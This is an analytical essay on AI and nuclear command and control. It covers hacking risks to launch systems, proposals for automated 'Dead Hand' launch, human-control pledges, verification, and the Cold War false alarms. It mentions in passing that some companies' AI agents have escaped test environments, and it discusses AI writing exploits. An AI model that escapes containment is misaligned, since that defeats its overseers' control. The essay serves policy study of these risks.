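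A warning network can't have a perfect air gap, because it needs a constant supply of data from outside. Borja sees the infrared satellites that detect launches as one possible way into the missile force. Most of the test results for these satellites are secret, but documents released in 2016 showed that testers had found security problems and had never completed a full simulated attack.

Old equipment offers a different kind of protection, but only a partial one. In 2016 government auditors found that the nuclear force still used eight-inch floppy disks, and generals have argued that the age of such machines keeps them safe from hackers. Age does help, because an old floppy disk holds so little that malicious code is hard to hide on it, and computers don't automatically run programs from floppies as they may from a USB stick. But the first ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the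 victim pays, spread on floppy disks in 1989. A more serious weakness is that old systems usually have newer parts added to them. When Pentagon testers examined decades-old networks that were widely believed to be safe, they found additions that the original designers had never planned for and that might let an attacker in.

The military used to design most of its nuclear electronics itself, so an enemy could not buy a copy to practise on. New systems contain more commercial parts, and companies in several countries may have designed, made and assembled a single component. A malicious feature built into a chip is almost impossible to find afterwards. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the Air Force had not followed some of its own precautions against such tampering in three programmes, including the infrared satellites and the terminals that had lost or garbled emergency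 messages.

Maintenance creates a conflict between security and readiness. A missile under repair can't be launched, so taking one out of service requires higher-level approval and often weeks of planning. Known flaws therefore last longer in missiles than in office computers, which get frequent updates. Repairs can also introduce new faults, as happened with the replacement card in 2010.

An insider could help an attacker past several of these barriers, possibly without knowing it, like the person with the USB stick. Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, wrote in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that an insider might work with hackers. The two-person rule is probably little help against corrupted software, because a second technician can watch every step of an installation and see nothing wrong.

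Official reviews have found enough bad practice to make these concerns realistic. In 2018 government auditors reported that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of new American weapon systems and worked largely unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted messages. The auditors later confirmed that their study had included nuclear weapon systems, but did not say whether the testers had taken control of any of them. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, China has also attacked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads. That agency does not send launch orders, so the attack is evidence that China is interested in nuclear secrets, not that it has access to the missiles.

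Futter concluded that hacking mostly magnifies existing problems of nuclear command, though it changes some of them. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, was more pessimistic, warning that dependence on modern computers could cause deterrence to fail or lead to nuclear war. Lin suspected that American nuclear operations, from looking after the stockpile to launching the weapons, were far more vulnerable than policymakers realised.

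### What modernisation changes

The United States is replacing much of this equipment, including the Minuteman missiles themselves. One official estimate put the cost of modernising the arsenal at $263.8 billion over ten years. Some experts asked VICE News why the country should spend billions on replacing a fairly safe system with one that might be easier to attack. One reason is that the old parts are wearing out and becoming hard to replace. Another is that new equipment lets engineers build in security from the beginning. Borja cites research on safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, which found that most errors arise during design but are discovered only in later testing, when they cost more to fix.

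Modern warning networks are harder to blind than the old ones, according to Schneider. For most of the nuclear age, warning of an attack depended on a few satellites. Now many sensors feed data into a small number of processing centres, which can compare the readings and discard those that don't fit. Corrupting one sensor therefore achieves little, but corrupting the data inside a processing centre could give everyone who relies on it the same false picture. Schneider thinks the software that sorts the data is especially vulnerable, since operators may not understand it well enough to notice small changes.

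AI is likely to become part of that software. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, check and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that governments have a limited understanding of the risks. Earlier safety reviews could assume that a system would mostly behave as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The organisation doubts that either assumption holds for advanced AI, and wants every nuclear state to carry out regular independent reviews that take AI into account.

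### Why a launch by hacking remains unlikely

Defenders of the present arrangements argue that an attacker would have to defeat many different protections, some of which are not computers, so their case doesn't depend on every computer being secure. War on the Rocks cited communications with no outside links and several layers of physical security. It judged that an attack as sophisticated as Stuxnet on nuclear weapons would need a state's resources, "in the billions of dollars", which would rule out terrorists and even very gifted hackers.

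AI has weakened part of that argument by taking over some of the specialists' work of finding flaws and writing exploits. But a model can't carry a USB stick past a guard or slip a chip into a factory's supplies without people who help willingly or are tricked into helping. It also can't test an attack on a copy of the network unless somebody steals one. AI therefore makes the software work much easier but helps much less with getting access, which is probably the harder part of attacking a nuclear network.

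The strength of layered protection depends on whether the layers fail independently. As an invented example, suppose an intruder has to pass five barriers and has a one in ten chance at each. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all five is one in 100,000. Now suppose a single insider could open three of them, and the intruder has a one in ten chance of recruiting that insider. The intruder then has to recruit the insider and pass the other two barriers, and the chance of success rises to one in 1,000. The 2010 outage is a small example of a shared failure, because one loose card cut off both the crews' view of the missiles and their ability to block commands from the air.

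The human crews are the best reason to think the real chance is very small, though in a crisis they would have less reason to doubt a forged order and less time to check it. Borja proposes giving up the policy of launching on warning and accepting slower launches in return for more safety. For example, the military could use the physical locks that protect missiles during maintenance every day. A team would have to unlock each missile by hand, which would take minutes to hours. Defenders of a quick launch object that an incoming attack might destroy the missiles before they could be launched. Anyone who thinks the submarines are enough to deter an attack should find that risk acceptable.

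### When spying looks like preparation for attack

An intruder who intends no harm can still be dangerous. Lindsay points out that states have reasons to break into one another's nuclear command systems, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable the weapons in wartime. Spying and sabotage start in much the same way, because both require a hidden way in that will last. A government that discovers foreign code in a command network can see what the code has done so far, but may not be able to tell what the intruder meant to do next or whether there is more code it hasn't found.

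The government's guess will depend on what it knows of the other side's plans. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) describes US plans to stop enemy missiles "left of launch", meaning before they take off, partly by attacking the computers that control them. A Chinese or North Korean officer who found American code in a missile network would have good reason to think of those plans. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows a nuclear strike if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is imminent.

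The risk is greater during a conventional war, when both sides expect attacks. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) argues that cyber operations make it more likely that a conventional war will turn nuclear without either side having planned it. One reason is that some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If American hackers broke into a Chinese communications network to locate China's warships, and the same network carried orders to nuclear missiles, Chinese commanders could conclude that the United States was preparing to destroy those missiles and that they must use them soon or lose them. Acton has warned that Russia or China could create the same danger by damaging American nuclear communications while trying to win a conventional war.

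The evidence so far gives some reason to expect restraint. Schneider reviewed studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, and found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. People seem to react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs, and they have tended to be very cautious about nuclear alarms that hackers might have caused. But none of those crises involved a nuclear power that believed it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, which is the situation that worries Acton.

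Blair wanted rival states to agree to stay out of each other's nuclear networks. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because successful spying goes undetected, and it would require each government to give up intelligence it values. AI agents could make the agreement harder to keep. A government might tell its agents to avoid nuclear systems, but some companies' agents have already escaped from test environments. An agent searching a shared network for information about warships might also be unable to tell that the next computer it enters belongs to the missile forces.

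## Giving machines authority to launch, and the promises not to

If a government gave an AI system the authority to launch, the system would already have the codes, message format and trusted channel that an intruder would struggle to obtain together. The Soviet Union moved towards such an arrangement during the Cold War, and two American strategists have proposed going further. Four nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control, but the wording of their promises leaves much open to interpretation.

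### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers usually call Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that did nothing until somebody activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

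In this account, a person still made the final decision, and the machine only determined which person. Other accounts leave out the official. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes sensors that would have launched all the remaining Soviet missiles after detecting flashes and a surge of radioactivity. In David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the system becomes "ultrafast and automated" after the leadership gives the order. These accounts may describe different stages, with a person giving permission early on and the launch happening automatically afterwards, but the difference matters to anyone who cites Perimeter as a precedent for handing the decision to a machine.

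Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter's present state comes from a few Russian officers. In 2011 the commander of the missile forces said that it still existed and was on "combat duty". Viktor Yesin, who commanded the same forces in the 1990s, later said it had been improved and was working. Both men had a reason to say so even if it was false, because such a system deters an attack only if the enemy believes it works. Their remarks don't show what role an officer now has, or whether engineers have added any modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form.

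If the description that includes an official is right, a false report of missiles in flight could not trigger Perimeter, because the system requires an actual explosion and a loss of communications. It might even make a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. The danger is greater if the leadership has activated the system in a crisis. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could then leave an official in a bunker with the authority to launch and very little idea of what had happened.

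### The argument from shrinking warning time

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force officers, made the best-known case for an American system in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019). They argued that a president would have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, missiles later cut the warning to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to cut it again. Some cruise missiles fly low, hide behind terrain and are hard for radar to see, and a Russian company sells one launched from what looks like an ordinary shipping container. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course in flight. Lowther and McGiffin quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after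 launch.

Six minutes is too short for the present procedure because, by Blair's timings, the president's briefing doesn't begin until minute 9. An enemy could also aim its first missiles at the command system to prevent a launch order from going out.

Lowther and McGiffin saw four ways to respond. The United States could:

- build forces that can survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide how to respond afterwards;
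- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming;
- place its own fast missiles near its rivals, in the hope that equal danger would bring them to negotiate;
- build a command system based on AI.

In the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI system would detect an attack, choose the matching response from those the president had approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this would be "far more" than a dead man's switch like Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the actual launch decision to a computer. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal comes close enough to make Lin's claim doubtful, although its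 supporters could reply that the president would have made the decision in advance.

The article is more hesitant than its title. It calls AI "no panacea", says its failures are numerous, and accepts that no machine can learn nuclear war by repetition, as one learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It also says that with six minutes at most, AI would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Lowther and McGiffin said they mainly wanted the problem taken seriously, whichever option the country chose. In a follow-up that October, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) admitted that the response had been mostly critical and that the title was meant to provoke. The two repeated the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024).

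Lowther and McGiffin are right that some attacks would leave no time for a considered decision, but it is much less clear that a faster decision is the remedy. An automated launch begins after the enemy's missiles are in the air, so it would save few of the people they are aimed at. Its value lies in deterring the attack, and submarines already do that without requiring a fast decision. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on survivable forces means accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and an expensive change to a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. Of these, only the expense of changing the plan is clearly a reason to prefer automation.

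A better argument for letting machines launch is that an attack might kill everyone entitled to give the order. But a president can prepare for that by giving military officers conditional authority to launch. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study. Delegating to officers has its own dangers, including a rogue commander, but an officer can wonder whether the attack is real.

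### Whether an automated threat is more believable

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence. Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, asked whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail, though they opposed the idea.

Nuclear threats between nuclear-armed states are hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could make its threats more believable by taking steps that raise the risk of war and leave the outcome partly to chance. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. Automating the launch of nuclear weapons would be like throwing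 out the wheel. The prospect of retaliation wouldn't deter a computer unless someone programmed it to respond that way, so a threat it controls might be easier to believe.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. Both versions add that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces this way, and said whether Britain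 should take part.

The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of Members of Parliament. The table gives the effect of the automated version compared with the version in which Putin decides.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Expected risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
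| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The first survey told participants that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the second and third surveys because a real system might include an override. The MPs read both versions, in random order, whereas each member of the public read only one.

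The MPs thought the automated threat no more likely to end in a nuclear attack, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have felt that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

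The effect is real but small. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, and they were answering a questionnaire in peacetime. *Out of the Loop* also reports a third version, in which Putin gives a vague warning without mentioning nuclear weapons. The MPs' opposition to crossing the line, measured on a seven-point scale, rose 0.39 points when the vague warning became an explicit nuclear threat, and only 0.18 more when the threat was automated. An aggressor could therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat while keeping control of the weapons.

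A real aggressor would also have to convince people that the system existed. Two intelligence services assured the participants that it did, but no state would show an enemy its source code, and a state that could gain from automation could gain at less risk by pretending. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) replies that a threat need not be certain to work, and that recent progress in AI makes such a claim technically plausible. It judges that the claim would be most believable from a leader losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust the army, though such an autocrat would have reason to distrust the programmers as well. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. That is probably right about the deliberate handover of a whole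 arsenal, but it is harder to rule out a desperate government switching on a limited system for a few weeks.

### Objections to automated launch

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists several dangers that apply here: mistakes by machines, accidents, the speed of events, and the loss of "firebreaks", the points at which a person has to stop and choose.

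A launch system would have to work for decades without a mistake. Suppose that it assesses the warning data once a minute and wrongly detects an attack once in a million assessments. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it would start a nuclear war by mistake about every two years. Engineers could lower the error rate by requiring different kinds of sensor to agree, as the present system does, but they would have no good way to prove that it was low enough. There is almost no data from real nuclear wars on which to train or test such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a machine-learning system, which finds its own rules in data, is harder to check than one with fixed rules like Perimeter.

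People may also give a machine data that fits their fears, and its results can then make those fears look objective. In the Soviet Union, a computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop*, officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

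An automated system may also leave nobody to stop a mistake once it has begun. In 2010 automated trading wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market then recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be undone. Slow human responses can also calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk, one panellist argued at a meeting of more than sixty specialists in Washington in February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In the Estonian story, a Russian radar that misidentified a training flight as a strike aircraft could set off the attack while both governments were still negotiating.

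An override would reduce this danger but also weaken the threat, because if Putin could switch the machine off, NATO would have to guess what he would do, much as it does now. The threat is most believable when nobody can switch the machine off, which is also when a false reading is most dangerous. No design can avoid this trade-off, because the blackmail works only to the extent that the machine is beyond control.

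Automation would also change what a hacker would have to do. An intruder in today's American system needs several secrets and must then deceive the crews. In an automated system, corrupting the sensor data might be enough, because the machine would supply the genuine codes.

Rivals would also react to an automated arsenal. They would have reason to hide their own weapons better, which would do no harm, but also to fire them sooner or automate them. If two states automated their arsenals, each machine would respond to the other's movements faster than either government could follow. In the British surveys, the automated threat did not raise support for military spending more than the ordinary nuclear threat did. This is only weakly reassuring, because the ordinary threat had already alarmed participants, and they were members of the public rather than the officers who would plan the response.

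### What the US military wants from AI

American commanders want AI for the work around a launch decision and have not asked for machines that can make it. In October 2024 the head of STRATCOM said that advanced AI would give commanders "decision advantage", and also saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In March 2026 the next head said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Both remarks appear in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group.

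"Integral" may overstate how far this has gone. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to ordinary planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Both statements can be true if STRATCOM uses AI heavily for analysis but hardly at all in the launch process.

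The specialists at the Washington meeting sorted the possible uses into eight groups. They placed research on weapons at the safer end and advice to decision-makers among the most dangerous uses. In between, they put maintenance, logistics and training; drafting war plans; routing messages; and monitoring sensors, including early warning. The last group, directing the forces, ranges from more resilient communications to a fully automated launch. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which a government adopts a tool for a harmless purpose and gradually starts using it for a sensitive one. It recommends requiring new tests and new permission for any such move.

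### Who has promised what

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to human control. The 2022 American statement uses the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means a machine cannot complete an action without a person's decision. Lin quotes the main texts, which differ more than the common description suggests.

| Statement | Who made it | What it keeps under human control | What it leaves open |
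|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Everything below the political level |
| Paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
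| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning, targeting and the sending of orders |

These are all statements of policy, not treaties, so a later government could abandon any of them without breaking a legally enforceable agreement. The Biden administration issued the American review. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from the understanding with Xi. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress could strengthen the limits through oversight, reporting requirements and the annual defence bill.

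Russia is the only state known to have built something like an automated system, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, it has made no such pledge. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to any of the four statements.

The most useful word in these texts is "informing", because warnings and intelligence inform a president's decision. Lin imagines a command system in which AI does everything from reading the satellite data to confidently recommending what to do, with no human involved until the leader says yes or no. Lin thinks this would technically count as keeping a human in the loop. On a strict reading, the wording that the United States, Britain and France shared in July 2022 would forbid it, because no human would control the actions that informed the decision. But the governments have never published a list of critical actions, so an official who wanted such a system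 could argue that a final human check was enough. Britain's separate AI strategy and the Biden–Xi statement are looser, and on their own would hardly restrict such a system.

A leader in that position would have little basis for a decision except the machine's confidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the leader even less likely to refuse. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which are no more precise but at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do. Nuclear Threat Initiative staff ask what meaningful control could be if leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not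 agreed on definitions or on any way to hold anyone to account.

Wider agreements have made less progress. The Biden administration sought support for a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but left each country to decide what words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" meant. In September 2025 an international commission of experts recommended that governments bar AI programs from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The commission's advice is not binding. The South China Morning Post reported that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, but thought that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force.

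The United States and China have more room to act. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, describes the 2024 understanding as a clear red line. In May 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi in Beijing, the American think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm the understanding and refer AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. At the meeting, they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

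Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, proposed extending the understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which reported this, also described another Chinese expert's warning that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That expert wanted shared terminology, joint or parallel exercises, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese proposals complement each other, since Sun's would bring in more states and talks between specialists could settle what the promise covers. The promise's unclear coverage is the bigger gap, because Russia could sign the 2024 sentence as it stands and still automate everything up to the last decision.

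### Whether anyone could check

Lin argues that even if all nine states agreed on a precise limit, none could know whether the others were keeping to it. Arms control treaties have worked partly because satellites can see missile silos, submarines under construction and test flights, but they cannot see software. Inspectors in a command centre could not tell what a computer was doing without reading the code running on it, and even then a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should not rely on one.

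Schwartz and Horowitz accept nearly all of this and still want a treaty against automated launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* they write that checking compliance might well be impossible, but that a state caught automating launch would face worse consequences if it had formally and publicly promised not to. They also propose writing the ban into each state's own law and threatening sanctions against any state that intelligence services catch building such a system.

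Lin's argument is strongest for the AI that most worries Lin in this context, which could help a state find and destroy its rival's weapons, for instance by tracking submarines. A state that secretly broke an agreement on such AI would gain a large advantage, so each side would expect the other to cheat. By contrast, most leaders would give up little by promising not to automate launch, because they want to keep that power for themselves. An automated system is also useless for blackmail while it stays secret. An aggressor who wanted to frighten NATO with one would have to announce it, and so admit to breaking the treaty. Only a purely retaliatory system like Perimeter would be worth having in secret, and even then its owner would lose the deterrent effect.

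A treaty against automated launch could therefore do some good without inspections. It would do much less to limit AI in warning and planning, where a state would benefit from breaking the rules, might break them by accident, and would not be seen doing so.

Lin recommends that each state set its own limits on those uses, and gives six signs that an application is less risky: mistakes would do little harm, companies are already doing something similar, people have time to review the results, somebody can check them against the facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and the worst failure can be contained. AI that predicts when a missile part will wear out has nearly all of these, but AI that tells a president whether an attack is under way has almost none. A mistake about an attack could be catastrophic, people would have only minutes to review the result, and they couldn't be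 certain it was right until something exploded. Lin also sees uses that would strengthen human control, such as flagging warning signs in the records of people who work with nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to undergo independent "fail-safe reviews" to check whether it is respecting its own limits. The reviews cover everything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. AI makes them more necessary because the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many of the people who run nuclear forces don't understand the models. The Federation of American Scientists would add tests designed for each use, and would test the operators and the software together. A model can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at another, and an officer who has seen it do only the first may trust it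 with the second as well.

A review is useful even when rivals don't trust each other. If the United States discovers a dangerous dependence on AI in its own warning system and removes it, Americans and Russians are both safer, whatever Russia does. But the findings are secret, so they don't reassure a rival. A government could partly address this by publishing the limits it has set, such as a rule that no AI assessment reaches the president until an officer has checked it against the original sensor data. The rival could not verify that officers followed the rule, but it would know what they had been told to do, and defectors, leaks and intercepted messages might eventually show whether they did it.

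Governments have a stronger interest in the reviews than in any treaty, and can begin them on their own. The reviews are also more likely than a treaty to catch changes that nobody decided to make. A review might find, for example, that software an agency bought to sort satellite images now determines which images the warning officers see. The state would not have broken its promise, because a human would still give the order to launch.

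## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning officers dealt with false data about nuclear attacks long before anyone proposed giving them AI. In November 1979 and June 1980, American computers showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed nonexistent American missiles. People caught the error each time, but the false data entered the systems at different points, which affected which checks could expose it.

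### A training scenario on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, in the Pentagon war room and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the forerunner of STRATCOM, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with attack simulation software, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Planners had designed the simulation to look convincing, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes its unmistakable signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

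Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, includes the report that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Officers at Strategic Air Command and in the war room noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. The sensors were working normally and had detected no missiles. The war room called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders and is one level below the conference that includes the president. Brown wrote that the participants rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

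Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, but the president was not on board. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which gave American diplomats instructions for briefing NATO allies, mentioned the fighters but not the command post.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger", in a message passed on by the secretary of state, Vance (1979). He was especially alarmed by reports that no senior American official had known about it at the time. American officials drafted a reply calling the complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the draft gratuitously insulting, and wrote that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them was disturbing.

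Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors immediately, helped on the second day by 72 hours' notice of the test. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

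### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a 46-cent chip apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for transmission after the computers had analysed the sensor data. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they showed no missiles, and NORAD's staff had no way to see what they were sending.

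The first false numbers appeared on 28 May 1980, for about six seconds, and nobody put any forces on alert. The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs this sequence from official accounts, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
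| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 to 4 | NORAD says no sensor has detected anything; SAC's crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The war room's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The war room calls a missile display conference, the lowest level |
| 24 | The war room raises it to a threat assessment conference |
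| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the war room's screen reportedly showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

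This makes it odd that the war room raised the level of the conference ten minutes after convening it. The senators wrote that the duty officer did so to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already said the information was false by minute 15. Raising the level also automatically triggered actions, including the take-off in the Pacific.

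On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. A software change meant to catch them had failed. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though the command posts already knew the system was producing false messages. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display, although NORAD had immediately said it had no confidence in the data.

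SAC had reason to react early, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape a missile from a submarine, and crews can switch their engines off again. But the precaution would be riskier if the other side saw it and took precautions of its own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official could only express hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

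One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and the false count jumped from 200 to 2,020.

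NORAD removed missile counts from its test messages and installed a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

In the Soviet case, the sensor itself produced the false signal. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a satellite network that had entered service that year. A siren sounded and a screen showed a warning of a missile launch from the United States. Warnings of four more launches followed, and the computer rated the reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

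Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer a likely explanation in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, though they call it a guess. The satellites detected missiles by the infrared glow of their exhaust, and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up. Clouds above most of the absorbing air could have acted as mirrors, reflecting concentrated sunlight into the sensor. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, which fits this explanation.

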